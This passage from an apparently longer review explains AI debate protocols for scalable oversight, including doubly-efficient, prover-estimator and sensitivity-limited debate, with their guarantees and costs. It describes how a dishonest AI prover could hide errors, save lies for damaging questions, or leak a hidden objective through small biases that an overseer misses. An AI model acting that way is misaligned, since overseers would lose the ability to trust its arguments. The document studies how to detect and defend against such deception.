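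Mechanical steps are easier to check because nobody has to predict a human's answer. *Verde* (2025) applies a similar method to companies that run machine-learning programs for a client. If two companies report different results, a referee finds the step where their computations diverge and reruns only that step. The alternative, a cryptographic proof that the computation is correct, takes about 15 minutes for a single training step of a fairly small neural network.

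The prover can write its own plan for studying caffeine and justify each part, so the researcher need not supply the instructions. Checking the justification then becomes part of the written record. During training, humans answer the judge's questions. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have them continue to debate without human involvement, and users would trust an answer if the rival found no fault with it.

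### When people disagree about a step

Because two experts may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, the second version of the protocol works with probabilities. The prover claims that following the instructions, with real people answering the questions, would produce a "yes" more than two-thirds of the time. The claim counts as false if this would happen less than one-third of the time, and the guarantee does not cover cases in between.

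The debaters take the steps in order, and each step produces one bit, such as 1 for "flawed" and 0 for "sound":

1. The prover states the probability that the bit is 1, given the results so far.
2. The two sides jointly draw a random number. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. For example, 0.62 and 0.91 give 0.53. The bit is 1 if the result is no higher than the stated probability.
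3. The rival accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If the rival stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many people. The prover wins if the share who answer "yes" is close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise loses.
5. If the rival never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

Suppose the prover says there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a study. If the draw is 0.53, the study counts as flawed and the prover leaves it out. If the rival objects, human raters assess the study, and the prover wins if about 75% of them find a clear flaw.

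If the prover drew the random number alone, it could state an accurate probability of 75% and then pick whichever result helped its case. The rival would have nothing to dispute, since either result was possible. When both sides supply a number, the result is random as long as one of the numbers is. The protocol uses cross-examination to ask separate copies of the debaters for these numbers, so that neither side can adjust its number to the other's.

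This version allows for disagreement among people but not for shared mistakes. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw that isn't there, 75% is the correct report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people give wrong answers to some of the questions.

### How small errors add up

Noise gives a dishonest prover a new way to hide an error. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a lawyer approves all 1,000 clauses, and each clause has a 99.8% chance of approval. The chance that all of them pass is only 13.5%, so the claim that the contract is acceptable is false. But a prover who reports 100% for every clause makes the contract look certain to pass, even though each report is off by only 0.2 percentage points.

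Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this problem with a number K, the *Lipschitz constant*, which measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the result. Let M be the instructions, O the real human answers and O′ any other set of answer probabilities. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input and every O′,

|Pr[M says yes with O] − Pr[M says yes with O′]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

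If K is 5, for example, shifting every answer's probability by at most one percentage point changes the chance of a "yes" by less than five points. K can be about 1,000 for the contract, and is about 1 for instructions that pick one clause at random and ask one lawyer about it.

The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. It would not help with the noisy contract, where K² is about a million but a lawyer could read all 1,000 clauses instead. If each clause had a fixed answer, the same contract would need only one check.

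Even when K is small, the proof asks for an enormous number of answers. The judge takes 192 × d² × ln 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, this gives

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to a single question. In return, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 60% and a false one with probability at most 40%. About 130 repetitions, decided by majority vote, would bring both error rates down to about 1%.

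The figure of 19.9 million comes from the generous margins and loose inequality used in the proof, so it shouldn't be used as a design target. With d = 30 and a sharper standard inequality, the same reasoning needs about 133,000 answers and still separates true claims (accepted at least 61% of the time) from false ones (accepted at most 43% of the time). A developer would start from how large an error the estimate can have without changing the conclusion. For example, estimating a share to within ten percentage points, with 98% confidence, takes about 230 answers.

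Irving checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the protocol's correctness but counts only oracle queries as computing time. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

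### What the writing costs

The judge in the code-review example settled the dispute by looking up one version number, which the coder had not mentioned until the reviewer asked about it. Under doubly-efficient debate, the coder would have to state in advance which version of every library the production system runs, what each call does in that version, and why each function returns the right value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their later paper on prover-estimator debate that the documentation must already answer any plausible critique. The judge still reads very little, but the coder has to write the whole argument and the reviewer has to search it, so their work grows with its length even if only one line is in dispute.

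*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that AI reasoning should be expressible in steps that people can judge, with at most a polynomial increase in length, because human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations. But a polynomial increase can still be far too large, as when 1,000 steps that use shortcuts expand to a million.

Later protocols try to avoid this burden by expanding only the disputed parts of an argument. These protocols have to deal with obfuscated arguments again, because the prover no longer writes everything down.

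### Choosing among arguments that win

A prover can give accurate reports, win with a true claim, and still influence what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover also wants to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about the cause. It can prove the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to neglect. The verdict is correct, and the rival has no false statement to challenge.

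Holland and colleagues' framework, *strategic interactive oversight*, treats a verification protocol as both a test and a communication channel. The prover's task objective is to win. It also has a hidden objective, which it pursues by choosing among the strategies that win often enough.

They apply this to the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate. The prover knows a hidden fact, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage, represented by Q as either +1 or −1. It estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small bias Δ if Q is +1 and subtracts it if Q is −1. The biased reports slightly change how often each bit comes out as 1, so the record carries information about Q.

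A larger bias Δ reveals more information, but an honest rival is more likely to notice it. If Δ is below 1/(16d), the rival will almost never stop the debate, and the prover's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the instructions themselves produce a "yes". If Δ is well above 1/(2d), the rival notices and the prover loses. Within the safe range, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it levels off.

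With the proof's constants, this leak is very slow. For K = 1, the safe bias is below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. If each bit is close to a fair coin toss and an observer knows all the honest probabilities, the observer could guess Q correctly about 51% of the time after 1,000 rounds. Reaching 98% would take almost six million rounds.

Debates in ordinary language could leak information much faster, because a prover chooses whole pieces of evidence. Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches a list at random for any marked item. If three-quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list, the first item found will be in that half 75% of the time. Every answer is correct, but which item the program returns still reveals something about the list. A prover that could choose which item to return could reveal the fuller half every time. Similarly, a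 rusted bolt and a badly made weld might both prove that a bridge is unsafe, but they suggest different causes. Holland and colleagues did not test this with language models, and they measure how much information the record contains, not whether a judge would notice or act on it.

Their partial remedy is a *sliding-window check*, which lets the rival object either to a single report, as before, or to a steady drift over the last W reports. If the rival objects to a drift, the judge samples all W steps and adds up the differences between the reported and measured probabilities. Random errors largely cancel, but a constant bias accumulates. If the bias is at least 1/(d√W), the prover wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

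Catching a bias of 1/(16d) requires a window of 256 rounds. With K = 1 and the proof's constants, the judge would need about 11 billion answers instead of 19.9 million. The check also detects only a bias in one direction. A prover could raise one report and lower the next, so that the differences cancel, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover Q.

A longer window catches smaller constant biases. If the window covered the whole debate, any constant bias that went undetected would keep Δ²T below 1/d², however long the debate was. But the judge would then have to check every step whenever the rival objected to a drift, and the purpose of the debate was to spare the judge that work.

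## Asking a rival for probabilities: prover-estimator debate

A reviewer who finds all the logic of a pull request in one giant function can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are. In ordinary debate, the reviewer would have to pick the faulty part and would lose after a wrong guess. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to remove this burden by asking the rival only how likely each part of the argument is to be right. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses the giant function as an example of an argument whose author may not know where the flaws are either.

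The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits the argument for her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong. She writes out only the parts of the argument that the debate reaches.

### The rules and the reward

Suppose the question is whether most of twelve trials of a drug found that it works. Eight of them did. A debate with d splits runs as follows:

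1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, here one for each trial.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They may depend on one another, so he can say that if one trial is unsound, another by the same team probably is too.
4. The protocol draws a yes or no for every subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out what these answers imply about the claim.
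5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the estimate in dispute.
6. After d splits, a human judges the remaining claim. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't fit it to the dispute.

In each round, Alice receives

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (v − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's estimate for the current claim, and a is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The value v is 1 if the drawn answers imply that the claim is true and 0 if they imply that it is false. In the last round, v is the human's verdict. The number k counts the splits still to come, including the current one, so it falls from d to 0 and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also gets an opening reward of ρ⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ if a yes or no drawn from Bob's first estimate matches her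 answer.

Until the last round, nobody needs to know the truth to calculate these rewards. The drawn answers come from Bob's own probabilities, so v − p measures, on average, how far his new estimates differ from his old one. Alice gains from a difference only if she predicted its direction.

### Stability, and why the stakes grow

The number ρ measures how much small errors about the subclaims can change the conclusion. Suppose Bob's overall probability for every subclaim is within ε of its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A split is *ρ-stable* if the probability that his estimates imply for the main claim must then be within ρε of that claim's truth value, however his errors are correlated.

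With eight of twelve trials in favor, ρ is 4. To overturn the majority, Bob has to reverse at least two of the eight, leaving six of twelve. He can sort the eight into four pairs and say that each pair has a 5% chance of being wrong, with never more than one pair wrong at once. Each favorable trial then has a probability of 95%, but the majority has only 80%, so errors of five percentage points in the trials become an error of 20 points in the majority.

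Bob can't do better than this, because eight errors of five points give him 40 points in total and every reversal of the majority uses up two trials. Li and colleagues get the same figure for any large set of studies in which two-thirds are in favor. The favorable share must drop by one-sixth of the total, which is a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is again 4. If nine of the twelve trials were in favor, ρ would be 3, and if all twelve were, it would be 2. If only seven were, reversing one trial would be enough, and ρ would be 7.

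The stakes grow by a factor of ρ because Bob can spread a lie about the main claim over the subclaims, which makes it look ρ times smaller. For example, in a debate with one split and ρ = 4, Alice correctly answers "yes", and Bob can either tell the truth or say 80%. The table shows what Alice earns on average.

| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | After the split | After the human's verdict | Total |
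|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, then 100% for each favorable trial | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 80%, then 100% for each favorable trial | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80%, then 95% for each favorable trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If Bob lies and then tells the truth, he contradicts himself by 20 points at a stake of one-quarter. If he keeps up the lie, the human's verdict shows he was wrong by five points at a stake of one. Either way, he loses 0.05, which is more than the 0.0125 he saved on the opening reward. In a longer debate, the same trade-off repeats at every split, so Bob gains nothing by putting off the truth.

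### Why hiding one flaw no longer pays

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. In the factoring example, each subclaim would say that a different interval contains no factor of the large number, and one of the ten intervals does contain one.

Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 1 in 10 chance of being the false one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the split. She then challenges Bob's 90% estimate for one subclaim as too low. She is probably right, but his estimate is off by only 0.1, or 1/q. If she splits that subclaim into ten more in the same way, Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can now gain only 0.01, or 1/q², before the protocol applies the stakes.

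Since the stakes grow, small gains would not protect Bob by themselves. He is safe because Alice's gains and losses cancel. When she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. Multiplying the result by a larger stake changes nothing.

This fails if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She could choose the false subclaim, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9 before the stakes are applied. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this case, Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same set of heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can also see her thoughts or her context. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects her to find arguments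 that Bob can't defend against.

### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Real arguments rarely contain exactly one error that is equally likely to be anywhere, so Bob needs a more general way to choose his probabilities. The proof takes this method from work on risk prediction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it means to give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, when that patient will either survive or not. They answer that a good predictor produces imaginary outcomes that an observer can't tell from the real ones.

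For example, suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that assigns everyone a 50% chance of survival is wrong about every patient. Yet if someone replaced the real outcomes with coin tosses, no observer with limited computing power would notice.

Formally, let D be any test that looks at a case and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. A predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a set of tests if, for every D in the set,

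|Pr[D = 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[D = 1 on outcomes drawn from the predictions]| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing a survival predictor. At the first level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient. At the third, it can run the predictor on patients it chooses, and at the fourth, it can read the predictor's code. Prover-estimator debate is close to the second level, since Alice sees the case and Bob's probabilities for it. The tests are small computations built from Alice's strategy. If Bob's probabilities pass all of them, any method Alice has for finding his errors works about as well on the true answers as on answers drawn from his probabilities, where she can expect to gain nothing.

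The proof constructs such a Bob by repeated correction. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, looks for a test that Alice could use to tell them from the truth, and adjusts the probabilities to weaken that test. A limited number of corrections is enough, so the finished strategy is fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, which the debaters may not be able to compute in feasible time. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks the exponential-time construction is probably unavoidable in general and lists this as an open question. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob.

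### What the theorem guarantees

Let V be Alice's total reward. The current version of the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in the argument, and that on all but a fraction γ every split is ρ-stable. Then Alice has an honest strategy that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, earns E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful.
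- **Soundness.** For every strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward over all questions to E[V] < Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. With ρ = 4 and one split, an honest Alice who is always right earns at least 0.0625. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions can be limited to 0.05 plus η, so lying earns her less than honesty whenever η is below 0.0125.

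Bob's strategy needs a circuit of size

O(q × 2³�q × n × d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits and any step may consult Alice's strategy.

The factor that makes the bound large is 2^(3q), which appears because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by a little more than eight. For twelve trials, this factor alone is about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that Bob uses "comparable compute" to Alice, but this is true only if q is treated as a small constant, as theorists do. A trained model might need far less compute than the proven bound, but the bound gives developers no reason to expect that Bob's task will take little compute when a claim rests on dozens of subclaims.

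The two parts together describe a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a stable outcome of a game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Alice commits first, and if she expects Bob to reply well to whatever she does, she earns the most by answering correctly. The proof shows that if γ is about 1%, and Bob's margin and the players' distance from equilibrium are each about 1% of the honest reward, Alice still answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

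Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting close to such an equilibrium by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against something near his best reply. Li and colleagues consider this kind of equilibrium much harder to train for than one in which each side has a single best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that small models trained in the protocol did not learn to reason truthfully.

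Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice can't find stable arguments she can answer, her average reward falls below the honest level, and developers can see that training has failed. A high reward is less informative, because a lying Alice can also score well when Bob is far from his best reply.

### The 2026 correction

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, and the current version, from July 2026, corrects it. The current version defines stability by limiting Bob's errors in *marginal* probabilities (his overall estimate for each subclaim), whereas the first limited his errors in *conditional* probabilities (his estimate for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones).

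Suppose that, in the example of the twelve trials, every conditional estimate must be within one percentage point of the truth. Bob then can't say that one bad trial makes another likely to be bad, so his errors are nearly independent. The chance that at least two of the eight favorable trials come out wrong is about 0.27%, so the argument looks very stable by the first definition.

If only the marginal estimates must be within one point, Bob can use his four pairs again, with a 1% chance for each. The majority now fails 4% of the time, about 15 times as often as before. His conditional estimates are badly wrong, since he says that if one trial in a pair is bad, the other certainly is. But Alice can exploit this only in the rare draws where the first trial comes out bad. Such coordinated errors count under the marginal definition, which is why the argument has a ρ of 4.

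The change also affects Beth Barnes's objection to the first version. She pointed out that its definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This excluded any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The current definition allows ρ to be greater than 1, so a claim that needs ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. Such arguments are no longer excluded outright, but a higher ρ reduces the guaranteed honest reward. With five splits, that reward is one in a million when ρ is 10, compared with 1 in 4,096 when ρ is 4.

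### Correct arguments that lose

An honest Alice can still do badly if her argument is more delicate than the protocol allows. Suppose the protocol sets ρ to 4 and the debate has four splits, but only seven of twelve subclaims at every level support the claim. Bob gives the true main claim a probability of zero. Without ever contradicting himself, he can spread this lie so that his error is 1/7 after one split, 1/49 after two and 1/2,401 by the end. Alice then scores 1/2,401, less than half the 1/1,024 she would get from an honest Bob. Training would therefore push her away from that argument even though she was right about everything.

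Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by comparing it to sensitivity analysis in a medical review, where researchers drop each study in turn and check whether the conclusion changes. Like Chen and colleagues' robustness condition, the restriction suits drug trials better than claims that a program has no faults. AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point.

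Barnes was impressed by the proof but thought the paper's title, with its claim of avoiding obfuscation, was "a bit misleading". She wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She had never considered soundness the hard part, since a judge can always reject every argument that might be obfuscated. She still hopes that obfuscated arguments will be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Otherwise, she thinks a better protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where the flaw was if an argument had one.

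If a debate depends on a single human judgment, Alice can make her argument stable by replacing that judgment with the majority of several independent pieces of evidence, so that no single mistake decides the outcome. The new argument reaches the right answer only if the evidence is independent. Eight trials that reuse one faulty set of patient records count as eight subclaims but can all be wrong together. Asking the human about each trial separately would not reveal that the trials share records, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can judge independence reliably.

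Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims. Irving notes that without this condition, anyone could make a problem look stable by turning it into a polynomial, as sumcheck does, because the polynomial's values at other points would provide endless extra evidence. But it's possible that neither Alice nor a human would know those values.

The human's mistakes can also undermine the protocol. Another reader asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to lead the human into contradictions, and Bob would then lose whether he agreed with the human or stayed consistent. Irving accepted that systematic bias can break the method even before training is considered. He was particularly concerned about using the method for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic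 about new safety schemes.

The soundness guarantee covers average reward over many questions, not the correctness of any particular result. If Bob's margin η is 1% of the honest reward, the bound allows Alice to lie on 1% of questions and score as well as if she never lied. A developer who cares about typical answers may accept this, but it is a serious weakness if Alice can choose which 1% to lie about, since she could save her lies for the questions where they do the most damage.

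## Rejecting arguments that one hidden error could overturn

Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to have learned to estimate probabilities well, and even then it limits only Alice's average gain from lying. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol that handles the same kinds of argument but replaces Bob's estimates with a calculation. Alice must give a definite answer to every subclaim. Without needing to know which subclaim is false, Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to error, in which case she loses, or draws one subclaim at random for her to defend.

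In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and Alice defends the paper's claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if most published papers on the question are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If most of the papers do not qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a wrong answer is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

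If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, one wrong answer can overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 2%. Under the protocol, he can reject the argument instead of searching for the error.

### The rules

Before the debate, the parties agree on a rule for deciding a claim from the answers to its subclaims (here, majority vote), the number of splits d, and a sensitivity limit ρ.

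1. Alice says whether the main claim is true.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't imply what she said about the claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, the same calculation gives each subclaim a probability, and Bob draws one. It becomes the new claim, and Alice must defend the answer she has already given.
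5. After d splits, a human answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches.

An honest Alice wins every time, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all the subclaims and keep every split within the limit.

### Hiding errors and looking for them

Call a set of answers a *sensitive block* if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. For the 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. *Fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask, gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and makes the total as large as possible:

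maximize Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the total and the limits are simple sums. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives weights t_i to single answers:

minimize Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the answers in B add up to at least 1.

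The two programs describe a game of hide-and-seek. Let R be their common value. Someone hiding errors could choose block B with probability w_B/R, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/R. Bob, who is looking for errors, picks answer i with probability tᵢ/R, so he hits any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/R.

Three cases show how it works:

- **All n subclaims must be true (AND), and Alice says they are.** Each answer is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 makes the total n. In the dual, each answer needs a weight of 1, which again adds up to n.
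- **A bare majority of 50 in 99.** Each of the 50 favorable answers is a sensitive block by itself, so the total is at least 50. The dual gives those 50 a weight of 1 and the other 49 a weight of 0, so the sensitivity is exactly 50.
- **A majority of 66 in 99.** Every sensitive block includes at least 17 favorable answers, so a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is enough. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

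With a limit of 4, Alice therefore needs at least 66 of the 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a split meets the ρ-stability condition from prover-estimator debate exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. Scaling down the block weights gives the coordinated errors that Bob could use in that debate.

*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) points out that restricting the weights to 0 or 1 gives the older measure, *block sensitivity*, which counts how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping. That measure would be 3 here, because only three groups of 17 fit into 66 papers. Using whole weights changes the dual more. It then gives the size of the smallest set of answers that meets every sensitive block, which *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) identifies with the number of answers needed to prove the result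 with certainty. That number is 50 here, because Bob would have to confirm 50 papers to be sure of a majority. If he accepts a 1% risk of missing the lie, 16 random draws from the 66 are enough.

Bob's weights don't have to be equal. Suppose a claim needs a majority of twelve drug trials to be favorable, which eight are, and needs all twelve to have tested the same drug. The dual gives the claim about the drug a weight of 1 and each favorable trial a weight of 1/2, for a total of 5. Bob then questions the claim about the drug 20% of the time. If he picked evenly among the thirteen subclaims, he would question it less than 8% of the time. The robustness condition of Chen and colleagues corresponds to even picking. Li and colleagues show that the sensitivity of a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers is at most about 1/ε, but it can be much lower.

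The calculation may be hard because a complicated rule can have almost 2^q sensitive blocks, which is manageable for a dozen subclaims but not for 99. For majority and AND, symmetry gives the answer directly. Bob can also prove that an argument is too sensitive by listing blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ.

### Why Bob can find an error he doesn't know about

Suppose Alice's main claim is false and her argument is within the limit. Her answers imply the false claim, so at least one of them is wrong. Correcting all the wrong answers would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. By the dual's condition, their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

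If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d splits, the chance that she is still defending something false when the human answers is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

Breaking a rule or exceeding the limit only makes her lose sooner. If Bob draws a true subclaim, she can answer honestly from then on and win that run.

As in sumcheck, Alice may adapt her answers to every earlier draw, but she must write them down before the next draw. If she doesn't know which of them are wrong, that doesn't help her. In the factoring example with ten intervals, all ten statements must be true, so the sensitivity is 10 and a limit of 4 rules the argument out.

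She could try splitting the search into two intervals at a time, which has a sensitivity of only 2. But after three splits she would have to defend a claim about an eighth of the original range, far too much for a person to check. The limit on sensitivity therefore works only together with the limit on depth.

### What three splits cost

With ρ = 4 and three splits, a single run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. The chance that 293 runs all miss it is at most (63/64)²⁹³, just under 1%. Those runs use 293 human judgments, one each, while the full tree of subclaims, with 99 at each split, has 99³ = 970,299 end points.

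The table shows how quickly this advantage disappears as arguments become more sensitive. The same kind of argument appears at all three splits.

| Alice's argument at each split | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of exposing a lie in one run | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 in favor | 1.98 | 1 in 7.8 | 34 |
| Any argument at the limit ρ = 4 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| Majority, 60 of 99 in favor | 5.45 | 1 in 162 | 746 |
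| Majority, 50 of 99 in favor | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last two rows, random draws are worse than reading everything. A judge could settle the bare majority by checking the 125,000 end points that Alice relies on, and could settle the AND by checking all 970,299.

The figure of 293 holds only if the human never makes a mistake. If the human wrongly contradicts Alice in 1% of runs, an honest Alice gets through all 293 only about 5% of the time, so the judge would have to count contradictions instead of rejecting at the first one. Contradictions would occur in about 2.5% of runs with a liar and 1% with an honest Alice, and telling these rates apart with 99% confidence takes roughly 1,500 runs. This still assumes human mistakes are equally common whether or not Alice is lying, and she would have every reason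 to change that.

### No checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They make the checker as strong as they can by combining the judge with an honest Bob and giving it the whole tree of subclaims. The checker can talk to Alice without limit and choose each question for the human based on the earlier answers. If it asks at most m questions and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then another possible set of human answers reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ.

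The proof again uses the hide-and-seek argument. Under the original answers, the checker has some probability of asking about each end point, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The tree as a whole has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ, so some sensitive block of end points has a combined probability of at most m/ρᵈ. If the human's answers in that block are reversed, the checker receives the same answers as before until it asks about one of the reversed ones. Adapting its questions to earlier answers therefore doesn't help it find the block.

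To be wrong at most 1% of the time in either case, the checker needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and three splits, that is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, so a better one could reduce the number by less than a factor of five. The bound applies to each particular argument, which is why Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*. They note that for trees whose end points are independent, the bound also follows from *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013).

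In doubly-efficient debate, the judge consults the human only once, even for an AND, because Bob has already predicted the human's answer at every end point. This result is consistent with the lower bound, which counts those predictions as questions.

It also requires the end points to depend on different questions. If all 99 parts of an AND depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Real arguments fall between these cases, because a reviewer's opinion of one clause often helps predict their opinion of the next.

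Finally, the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking. The proof that IP = PSPACE avoids this restriction by using the formula behind a computation, but Li and colleagues think it's implausible that anyone could do the same with a person. They are more hopeful about finding a weaker assumption about human judgment, or a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

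### A guarantee for each question, and a Bob who needs no training

Prover-estimator debate guarantees only an average chance of exposing false claims. The new protocol guarantees a minimum chance of exposing each one, so Alice can't escape that risk by choosing her questions carefully unless she knows where the human makes mistakes.

The incentives are also simpler than in prover-estimator debate, which relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues describe honesty in their protocol as a *dominant strategy*, one that a player can follow whatever the other does. If Bob happens to know which subclaim is false, he could do better in a single run by going straight to it, but the guarantee doesn't rely on this.

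Bob doesn't need to be an AI model, because he only solves a linear program and draws at random, which the judge's own computer could do. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a protocol with a single prover and the same guarantees.

Alice reduces the number of papers that need checking, even when a plain majority decides the question. In a very large literature, telling two-thirds support from one-half by sampling papers at random takes about 190 papers for 99% confidence. If Alice first commits to a list of the supporting papers, checking 17 papers from her list is enough to expose a false claim.

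In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a single-prover method for robust computations. The verifier returns the prover to a saved state before each question, much as in cross-examination. In their largest test, the verifier consulted the oracle about 76 times to check a computation with 67 million oracle calls. The oracle was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, so the test measured how much work checking takes, not the reliability of human answers.

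Replacing Bob with a calculation removes one difficulty in training, since developers no longer have to keep an estimator close to its best reply. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the new protocol would avoid the training failure that Guan and Hou saw in prover-estimator debate. With one run per question, a liar at the limit may still win 63 debates out of 64, so the training signal is weak. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect their protocol to need a number of debates on the same scale, ρᵈ, before training gets a useful signal. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should put learning at the center of scalable oversight, and these protocols illustrate why, since a proof that honesty can win does not show that a model will learn to be honest.

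### Arguments that depend on every step

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of an AND, because a proof is correct only if every step is. A proof of 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, and splitting it differently doesn't lower that. The natural way to divide any step-by-step check, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, is to claim that both halves are correct, then halve each one again. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, but reaching a single step takes ten splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

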